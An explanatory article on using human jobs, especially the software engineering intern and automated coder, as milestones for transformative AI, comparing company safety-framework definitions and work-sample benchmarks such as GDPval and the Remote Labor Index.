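# Human job performance as a milestone for transformative AI: the "software engineering intern" and similar markers

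## Why AI milestones are named after human jobs

A job-equivalent milestone is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do the work of a particular kind of human worker, such as a software engineering intern. Software companies hire these interns, who are students or recent graduates, for a few months to write, test and fix code under an experienced engineer. Forecasters predict when AI will reach such milestones, AI companies set them as goals or write them into safety policies, and officials use them to help decide when stricter rules should start. Most of these people mainly use the milestones to judge how close AI has come to something much larger, which usually goes by one of two names.

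### Transformative AI and AGI

The broader term is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was then running Open Philanthropy, a foundation deciding how much money to spend on the risks of AI, and wanted a term that left aside whether machines think or feel. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change he meant, since people also call ordinary technologies transformative.

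An effect of that size is hard to recognise in advance, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough. The first two involve work that people now do for pay. In the first, AI does everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. In the second, AI performs the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people. The third covers technologies such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they become powerful enough to drive the transition themselves. He called the result "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

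The other name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has many definitions. The most relevant one here is in the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported this wording in April 2018, when the Charter was new. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restates the company's aim that AGI should benefit everyone and offers no new definition.

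The Charter defines AGI by what a system can do, while Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, so a system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Karnofsky deliberately left room for an AI that transforms science but remains poor at much else that people do, which would be transformative without being AGI. A system that outperforms people at most paid work would be AGI, but it might not be transformative at first if the economy takes years to absorb it.

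### From the Turing test to the employment test

AI researchers tried other yardsticks before human jobs. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Other researchers used chess as the yardstick. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI research institute MIRI, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1976 expected a grandmaster-level program to bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that engineers would have had to reprogram it substantially for any other problem.

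In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with what he called the employment test. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a passage in which he names 22 jobs from an American job listing, including roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, marriage counsellor and computer programmer. To colleagues who would object that nobody could ever automate all of those, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He was still showing students the list next to the Turing test in his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

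Two details of Nilsson's proposal have lasted. He first required machines to perform the jobs, then required only the ability to automate those jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for unrelated reasons, as making buggy whips did. A system could therefore pass the test before anyone is laid off. Nilsson also wanted one general system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as Adams and colleagues quote him, rather than a collection of special-purpose machines. MIRI suggested turning the idea into a set of vocational exams, one for each economically important job, but conceded that this was a little unfair because probably no single human could pass them all.

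Expert surveys adopted the idea under the label "high-level machine intelligence". In the version that Karnofsky cites, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the phrase meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and her colleagues kept the label in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasts from the two surveys therefore refer to different milestones.

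### Remote workers, agents and interns

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Her method needed a concrete system that people could imagine training. One of her examples was a "virtual professional", a single program that could do roughly whatever an educated person could do from a computer with an internet connection, much faster and at no greater cost. This example left out manual jobs such as roofer's helper and dishwasher, which earlier milestones had included. Most later milestones have also been limited to work a person can do at a desk.

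The language models of the early 2020s could answer questions, but nobody could give them a job to do. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, thought that AI had more or less passed the Turing test and that the test had told people little about what AI could achieve. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make 1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposes a commercial test instead, which is whether an AI can earn a million dollars.

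Earning money takes an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A person gives the agent a goal, such as "find out why the checkout page crashes". The model chooses a first action, perhaps a search through the code, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses the next action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the program. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished, time or budget runs out, or a person steps in. A chatbot produces an answer and waits instead of continuing to act. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described a mature agent as one that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and works through them "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needs to. Redwood Research's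 *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the description in full.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the term "drop-in remote worker" for an AI agent that would join as a new hire does, learn how the company works, message colleagues, use the same software and finish projects alone. Such an agent would appeal to employers because they would have to reorganise very little.

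The newer markers are smaller than AGI. Anthropic added one based on an entry-level researcher to its safety policy in 2024, OpenAI made an automated research intern a public goal, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an "automated coder" that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. They differ a good deal in size, since an intern handles assigned pieces of work while a coding staff has to produce everything. Smaller markers are useful because they let people check a forecast before its deadline. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, complained that Anthropic had forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027 with hardly any checkable predictions for the months before, so outsiders would have to wait until the deadline to judge the forecast. Redwood's own reconstruction of the missing steps included a point at which AI, "with a bit of management", could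 functionally automate the job of a junior research engineer.

### What a job offers as a yardstick

Legislators and newspaper readers have met interns, so they have some idea of what an intern can do, how much supervision one needs and what might go wrong. They cannot get this from a score of 71 per cent on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI. Employers also pay a wage for the job, which gives a first idea of how much the work would be worth if a machine could really do it.

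Price alone can be a misleading measure of whether a machine has reached human level. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, observed that companies already pay more for some machines, such as microscopes, than for a human, and nobody concludes that microscopes have reached human level. The group also noted that people have many different skills, and a machine at least as good as a human at every one of them would be far better at many of them. Any AI that can only just do an intern's job will therefore have different strengths and weaknesses from a human intern. For example, Redwood Research's imagined AI junior engineer is much faster than a person but still needs help where most human employees would not.

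### Test scores, jobs and the economy

Much confusion about these milestones comes from running together three achievements: scoring well on a test, doing a worker's job, and changing the economy.

A test samples a few abilities. Davis, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that examiners designed human tests to tell humans apart, and that the results can be misleading when AI takes them. For example, a law graduate who passes the bar exam has almost certainly also learnt to follow a client's story, keep track of a case for months and notice when a document is missing, because people tend to acquire these abilities together. An AI can learn to answer the exam questions without acquiring these other abilities.

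Testing AI on real work tasks comes closer to measuring job performance, without measuring performance of a whole job. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. But an employer who gave a model the whole job would still need somebody to find the failures, and the study covers only tasks that a language model can attempt in text.

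Even AI researchers have trouble judging how tasks add up to a job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey that asked them when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. The date for occupations was about 70 years later, though the two dates should be close because an occupation consists largely of tasks. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, puts the gap in the following round at 56 years.

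Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two questions produced different answers. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question followed a series of specific examples, which may have made the problem feel harder. Some respondents may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task". Others may have answered about when employers would actually replace people, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, similarly describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment, a reading the question's wording was meant to exclude.

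A machine's ability to do a job does not determine its economic effect, because people may still end up doing the job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives the standard economic argument that, once prices and wages have adjusted, machines will not necessarily perform every task, even if they could perform every task better. Suppose an hour of computing earns its owner $500 in drug design and $30 in answering phones. While computing is scarce, the owner will use it for drug design and leave the phones to people, however well the machine could answer them. The argument depends heavily on that scarcity, and it does not show that the people answering phones will earn a living wage.

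AI can also have large economic effects without reaching any job milestone. Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab contrasts automation, where a machine takes over human work, with augmentation, where it helps the worker do more. At software companies, the share of code AI writes is only loosely related to how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research estimated in late 2025 that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, while some of those engineers estimated their own speed-up at 20 to 40 per cent.

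### Why programmers and AI researchers

Today's milestones draw on one of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, the computer programmer, and on one job outside it, the AI researcher. Programming is partly a convenient choice because the work is done entirely on a computer, so an agent doesn't need a body, and anyone can run the finished code to see whether it works. AI companies also employ many programmers and researchers, so they can compare a system with their own staff. Redwood Research expects the automation of AI research to be fairly easy to judge for that reason, at least for company employees. Pay is another factor, since the median software developer in the United States earns more than twice as much as the median worker, and a machine that could do the job would find buyers.

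The more important reason is that progress in AI can feed on itself. Building a better AI system is largely writing code and running experiments, so a system that does those things well helps to build its successor, which may do them better still. A paralegal milestone would matter to law firms, but automated paralegals would not speed up AI. OpenAI writes in *Built for broad benefit* that it expects AI doing AI research to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, noting that experts disagree about how strong the effect will be and that the evidence so far is mixed: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. If each advance did make the next one easier, though, decades of progress could happen in years.

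Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. The researchers most often named one in the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes their own field, ahead of science, health care and management. If they were right, a milestone set at the level of a full AI researcher would give little warning, since most other jobs would already be within reach of machines. A milestone set at the level of an intern, whose work is less advanced, would come earlier.

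## Writing the milestone so that it can be checked

An intern-level milestone gives early warning only if people can agree on when a system has reached it, and the word "intern" is not enough for that. In October 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said on a livestream that the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* that he would choose the company's latest model, GPT-5.6, over a human research intern "for most tasks". When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including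 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A system could meet Brown's criterion and still fail at the few tasks that make an intern worth having. It could also meet the September definition even if human interns did all of those tasks better, because that definition doesn't compare the system with an intern.

### What makes a milestone checkable

A good milestone lets two people who disagree about AI look at the same evidence and agree on whether it has been reached. It should also be hard to reach by a fluke. The milestone "a computer program writes a published book" would have been met in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared, a collection of odd prose and imagined conversations by a program called Racter. The book attracted interest only because a computer had written it. "An AI contributes to a software project unaided" has the same weakness, since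 a program that corrected spelling mistakes in the documentation would qualify.

Evidence that is hard to fake tends to arrive late. An employer who keeps choosing an AI over a person provides strong evidence that the AI can do the job. But employers decide slowly, and labour law or an overenthusiastic chief executive can influence them as much as how well the AI works. Test problems produce results within days but resemble the job much less. The most useful milestones describe the job closely enough that somebody can test for it before employers have acted.

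Using AI can also change the tasks that a milestone measures. Suppose the milestone is the share of open bug reports that an AI can fix. Companies will have AI fix the easy ones, so the remaining reports will get harder as AI improves, and the share it can fix could stay flat through years of progress.

### Seven decisions

Anyone writing a job-equivalent milestone has to decide which worker the system must match, which tasks it must do, how much help it may have, how often it must succeed, who judges the work, how much it may cost, and how long engineers may spend building tools around the model.

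Job titles cover a wide range of people, so a definition has to fix the grade, the employer and the date. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy named an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which means a junior employee at one company whose work needs only a computer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher bar, which a model reaches when it can do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI. If "any" means every, a model that cannot do one team's work falls short. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses a mid-career research engineer and measures the benefit against how the company's researchers worked in 2024, so that the comparison stays fixed as the job changes.

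The choice of tasks matters at least as much. An intern might spend one week fixing reported bugs and the next two finding out why customers abandon an order form. Only the bug fixes are "well-defined" when the intern starts. OpenAI's research intern has to handle well-defined tasks, but the definition doesn't specify what share of them, so on a literal reading a system that could do a tenth would qualify. Using the tasks that staff already give to AI would not solve the problem, because people tend to hand over what they expect to go well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecasts made a related complaint about its definition of AGI, which requires AI to match top experts at "virtually" all cognitive tasks. The reader argued that the definition is useless without a figure for "virtually", much like a forecast of when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light, because 99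 per cent is far harder to reach than 98.

Interns work under supervision, so an intern milestone has to allow some. An engineer who answers an agent's question about which database to use is giving ordinary help. One who reads the agent's plan, finds the mistake and points to the file that needs changing has done a good part of the work. "Under human direction" covers both. OpenAI counts how often a human intervenes to correct or redirect an agent, and found at least one intervention in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, but its definition sets no limit on them. Fortune (2026) describes the automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 mainly in terms of supervision, saying it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

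The milestone should also specify a success rate, the share of attempted tasks that the AI completes acceptably. At 50 per cent, somebody has to check everything and redo half of it, while at 95 per cent a manager might check only the important work. Interns fail too, so a sensible bar is the rate at which employers accept interns' own work. Researchers can also combine the success rate with task length to get a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours at 50 per cent will have a much shorter one at 80 per cent.

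Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have reached a milestone. For its research intern, OpenAI relied on its own measurements, in which an AI classifier grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. For the levels in its safety rules, staff compile test results into a report, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends a verdict using "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The rules provide for independent testing "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's rules say that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

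The advantage of self-assessment is that a company can see how fast its own research is going and outsiders cannot. Google DeepMind uses its own record of speeding up research as evidence because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating that research. But a company gains from declaring the milestone early if it has announced an AI intern as a goal, and from declaring it late if its safety rules impose duties at that level.

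Without a cost condition, a system that spent $10,000 on computing to do an intern's afternoon job would pass. Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", the only explicit cost condition in the definitions below. Someone still has to decide whether "all-inclusive" covers failed attempts, the time people take to check the work, and experiments that a human team would have run anyway. When computing prices fall, a system can reach a milestone that has a cost condition without becoming more capable.

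It is easy to overlook how much time testers have to build tools. Scaffolding is the software that turns a language model into an agent, and engineers can extend it so that the agent keeps notes or hands parts of a job to copies of itself. Better scaffolding can improve results for months after a model's release, with no change to the model. OpenAI therefore tests models with the best scaffolding available, and still treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one had a weekend to build tools and the other had three months. A human intern also gets time to settle in, with a mentor and an introduction to the code, so a milestone can reasonably allow time for building tools, provided it sets a limit.

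### Six definitions compared

The table also includes the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this milestone as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Anthropic has since dropped its definition. OpenAI's two safety levels come from the April 2025 version of its rules, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

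| Milestone | Wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research intern | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time | Kind of task; a person directs the work | Share of tasks, number of interventions, success rate, judge, cost, time for tools |
| Anthropic: entry-level researcher (former) | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Grade, employer, the whole job; a test on "representative tasks" | Which tasks are representative, success rate, cost, time for tools |
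| OpenAI: High level for self-improvement | Same impact as giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Grade, employer, 2024 as the baseline; company leaders judge | How to measure the impact, cost, time for tools |
| OpenAI: Critical level for self-improvement | Fully automated AI research: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Size of the speed-up, 2024 as the baseline; company leaders judge | What counts as superhuman or as a generation, how long the speed-up must last, cost |
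| Google DeepMind: research automation level 1 | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at comparable total cost | Employer, the whole job, cost | Success rate, what to count as cost, time for tools |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | The leading AI company "would rather fire its human software engineers" than give up AI for coding | The whole coding staff; AI's value against theirs | How anyone could observe the preference, how much damage the layoffs may do |

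None of the six includes a success rate. "Fully automate" might seem to imply one, but entry-level researchers don't succeed at everything either.

OpenAI's High level differs from most of the others because it describes an effect on the company. A set of tools would qualify if it saved each researcher as much time as a good assistant would, even if it did no part of an engineer's job from start to finish. If researchers hardly used a system, it would not qualify, even if it was as able as a mid-career engineer. Google DeepMind has a similar level for acceleration, which a model reaches once people have used it to speed up AI progress "substantially" compared with historical rates. Such levels are difficult to meet with a trick, but a company can confirm them only after the speed-up has begun.

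The Critical level has drawn the most detailed criticism. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model. An improvement of that size would have to take about four weeks, and the faster pace would have to be sustainable for "several months". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has no measurable definition of a generational improvement, has no method for comparing releases, and gives no number for "several months". It adds that self-improvement was the only category tracked in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that had no external evaluators.

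The critique would replace the level with a single measurement. Development would halt once the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, passed two months at a 50 per cent success rate, and an independent body would do the evaluation. That would be much easier to check. It would also be expensive, because testers would need many tasks that each occupy a skilled person for weeks or months. And it would measure the length of tasks an AI can complete rather than its ability to do research, so an AI could pass the threshold on long but routine tasks without being able to do research.

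### The intern milestone in full

Here is a version of the intern milestone with all seven decisions made. An AI agent reaches it by meeting every condition:

1. It matches the middle-ranked software engineering intern in the sixth week of a twelve-week summer placement at a large software company.
2. It attempts 200 tasks, drawn at random from everything such companies assigned to interns in the summer of 2024, including work the interns never finished.
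3. For each task it gets the written assignment, the code and documents an intern would have had, and at most two interventions of up to fifteen minutes.
4. Reviewers accept at least 70 per cent of its attempts, which is how often they accept the middle-ranked intern's work.
5. The reviewers are experienced engineers from outside the AI company, and they don't know whether a person or a machine wrote the code.
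6. An accepted task costs no more than it would from an intern, counting failed attempts and the time engineers spend helping and checking.
7. Engineers may spend up to eight weeks building tools around the model, and may not change the tools once the test has begun.

Suppose an imaginary agent attempts 200 tasks and reviewers accept 148 of them, or 74 per cent. They accept 126 of the 150 routine tasks (84 per cent), such as fixing a reported bug, but only 22 of the 50 open-ended ones (44 per cent), where an intern first has to find out what people need. Each attempt costs $900 in computing and engineers' time, so an accepted task costs about $1,216 ($900 divided by 0.74). An intern's attempt costs $1,200, or about $1,714 for each accepted task at a 70 per cent success rate. The agent has reached the milestone, but only just. With 200 tasks, chance alone could move its score by about six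 percentage points either way, so a careful author would also state how certain the result has to be.

The next table changes one condition at a time and keeps the agent the same. The figures are again invented.

| Condition changed | New version | Agent's result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | An intern in the first week, with 50% of work accepted | 74% against 50% | Yes |
| Worker | An intern from the top tenth, with 90% accepted | 74% against 90% | No |
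| Tasks | Open-ended tasks only | 44% against 70% | No |
| Supervision | No interventions | 52% against 70% | No |
| Success rate | 80% | 74% against 80% | No |
| Judge | The engineers who will have to maintain the code | 62% against 70% | No |
| Cost | Adds $200,000 for building the tools, shared among the 200 tasks | $2,568 against $1,714 | No |
| Tools | The model as sold, with no added tools | 59% against 70% | No |

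Each new version is a reasonable way to write the milestone, so somebody who wanted a particular verdict could defend the version that produced it. Changes can also cancel out. The agent fails if the milestone requires an 80 per cent success rate, but passes again, with 84 per cent, if the author also limits the test to routine tasks. The cost result depends on the number of tasks. If the $200,000 for tools is spread over 20,000 tasks instead of 200, it adds only $10 to each attempt, and the agent is cheaper than the intern again.

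### Why interns are an awkward yardstick

Companies hire interns partly to train them and to find out whom to offer a permanent job. Some accept that a summer's work will be worth less than it costs in pay and mentors' time, because they expect to gain a good engineer later. Comparing an AI with everything a company spends on an intern therefore makes the AI look better than it should, since part of that spending goes toward recruiting a future employee. Brown's preference for GPT-5.6 concerned tasks, and a company whose model did every task would still need to find next year's recruits. The number of interns that companies hire is weak evidence of whether AI can do interns' work. The Information expected human internships at OpenAI to be in short supply, but a company can cut internships to save money before AI can do the work, or keep them for recruitment long after.

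Interns also improve quickly. In the first week they may need help to get the program running, and by the twelfth some work almost like junior staff. An agent does not improve in the same way unless its tools let it keep notes about the company from one task to the next. The agent could be well ahead of an intern in June and behind the same intern in August, which is why the milestone above specifies a week of the internship.

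Interns also vary in ability. A strong intern may finish the planned project early and start another, while a weak one may take up more of a mentor's time than the work saves. The label also covers different groups. According to The Information, the candidates queuing at OpenAI's conference stand were young AI PhDs, whereas software engineering interns are often undergraduates. A system at the level of "an intern" could match a second-year student or someone about to become a professional researcher.

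The hardest problem is that the job changes as AI improves. PoliticsHome notes that companies historically employed junior developers for the basic coding that AI can now do easily. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Once AI has taken over the routine fixes, interns may spend the summer directing agents, checking their code and talking to users. If the milestone follows whatever interns currently do, it will keep moving as AI improves, and AI might never reach it. Fixing the tasks to those of 2024 solves that, but it tests a job that fewer and fewer people have. Old tasks may also end up in the training data for new models, which would inflate the results. Whoever writes the milestone also has to specify whether the human intern may use AI, because an intern with a good agent is much harder to beat than one without.

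### The automated coder and a choice no company faces

The automated coder milestone needs a far less detailed definition because it depends on whether a company would prefer its engineers or its AI. The company would consider reliability, supervision and cost when choosing, so the definition does not have to list them. No one has to lose a job for AI to reach the milestone, just as Nilsson's employment test required only the ability to automate jobs.

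One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that choosing between giving up its engineers and giving up its AI is a "purely hypothetical decision that no company actually faces". The reader added that the forecasters cannot settle an argument about this choice by imagining both outcomes, because close to the milestone a company that gave up either one would fall behind its rivals and go out of business. Far beyond the milestone the choice is obvious, but by then it no longer shows when AI reached the milestone. Between these points is a long range in which laying off the engineers might first be a catastrophe, then a serious setback the company could survive, and finally something it had already done because their work was not worth their pay. Unless companies pass through that range quickly, the milestone could be almost anywhere in it.

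The forecasters conceded the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying the alternatives they had considered "all seemed worse". They did not list those alternatives in their reply, but the obvious one, waiting for actual layoffs, has serious problems because layoffs come late and depend on employment law.

Another reader proposed measuring when spending on AI reaches a certain fraction of payroll, reasoning that a company that spends as much on AI as on engineers must value the two about equally. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, about the size of a salary. But spending would fall if computing became cheaper, even while AI did more of the work. A company might also spend heavily on AI because it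 makes its engineers more productive, which would be a reason to keep them.

Another weakness of the hypothetical choice is that it measures how much a company depends on AI as well as what AI can do. If agents stopped improving but engineers spent two years building systems too large to maintain by hand, giving up AI would hurt the company far more than before. The company might then prefer to lose the engineers, even though the agents had become no better at replacing them.

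The two people who forecast the milestone disagree about how demanding it is. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate is that an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year at an 80 per cent success rate, while Eli Lifland's is 125 years. A 125-year task is one that many people share, such as 50 engineers working for two and a half years. Lifland attributes most of the gap to two differences. Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate would be enough, and he thinks the relevant tasks take less time, partly because the two forecasters count parallel work differently. After making a small adjustment for how fast time horizons are growing, Lifland put his own requirement into Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, and the expected date moved from October 2028 to December 2029.

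## Testing an AI on samples of paid work

The intern milestone has a list of tasks and a pass mark, so researchers could test an AI against it. They have already built similar tests for other kinds of work. They collect samples of paid work, give an AI the instructions the workers received, and ask professionals to compare the results.

### From a job to a score

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the best-known of these tests. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product and chose from each the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly at a computer. To identify computer-based occupations, it had a language model label every task in the Department of Labor's catalogue as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of it, with more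 weight on the important and frequent ones. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses and concierges, although the test covers only what they produce on a computer.

The team then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) and had them write up tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn some notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide to handling reservations. Reviewers went over each task five times on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, and its results come from those.

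The professional's own product serves as the human result. Other experts in the same occupation then read the request and rank two or more unlabelled products. For each model, the team collected three attempts at every task and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each took over an hour, so grading one model took about a year of one person's full-time work. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

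The score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI's product or thought the two products equally good. Two experts judging the same product agreed about 71 per cent of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, but OpenAI still recommends human graders. The automated grader agreed with the experts less often on work from OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

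### GDPval's results and the cost of checking

At launch the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. In Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 slides on *GDPval*, the top model scored roughly 74 per cent and several models were above 50. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also runs GDPval tasks. In a mid-2026 copy of its ranking, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points, a score that is not a win-or-tie rate.

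The models were also very fast and cheap. GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than the experts, at 1/474 of the cost. But most of that advantage disappears once somebody has to check the work, as the next table shows. The last two columns are for a case where an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. A figure below 1 means the expert would have done better without the model.

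| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with checking | Cost saving with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

An average task takes an expert 404 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and the expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing its output. The expert rejects the output 61 per cent of the time and redoes the task, which adds an average of 246 minutes (0.61 × 404). The total is about 360 minutes, about 11 per cent less than the expert would take alone.

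At these speeds, a model has to win about 28 per cent of the time before it saves the expert any time. If a model won 74 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, the expert would work about 1.85 times as fast and spend half of the remaining time reviewing. This calculation overstates the savings by leaving out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, but it also understates them by assuming that nobody has to review the human's work.

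### Why matching the experts is not enough

Suppose graders compare an AI's work with an expert's on 100 tasks. They prefer the AI's work on 38 and the expert's on 50, and they call the other 12 ties. The win-or-tie rate is (38 + 12) ÷ 100, or 50 per cent, which OpenAI treats as parity in its slides.

That slightly favours the AI. A second expert exactly as good as the first, with the same 12 ties, would have won 44 of the other 88 tasks and scored (44 + 12) ÷ 100, or 56 per cent.

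The 50 tasks the AI lost are the bigger difficulty. OpenAI asked a new group of experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human expert's. They rated about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated about another 26 per cent unfit for use. They judged about 48 per cent usable but weaker than the human expert's work, and the remaining 23 per cent better.

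If the imaginary AI failed in the same proportions, its 50 losses would include one or two dangerous products and 13 useless ones. A wrong diagnosis and an ugly slide each count as one loss in the win-or-tie rate. To catch the dangerous products, an employer would need someone to check all 100, which would take about 180 hours at the pace of OpenAI's graders. OpenAI's exercise covered only GPT-5's losses, so it doesn't show whether human experts make such mistakes less often.

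GDPval's tasks are also easier to delegate than a job. Graders rated 89 per cent of them as well specified, whereas many of an intern's assignments are not. To test the effect of vaguer instructions, the team cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length by leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

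The model also gets only one attempt and cannot ask questions or respond to comments. The test leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues, a company's own software, or unwritten knowledge. The 220 published tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 tasks in the Labor Department's catalogue, about 14 per cent. An AI could therefore match the experts on every GDPval task and still be unable to do most of the work any of them does in a month.

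### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole pieces of work, because most of its tasks are complete projects that freelancers have already done. To build it, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The final index, once checked and cleaned, has 240 projects, for which the professionals reported a total cost of about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 28.9 hours.

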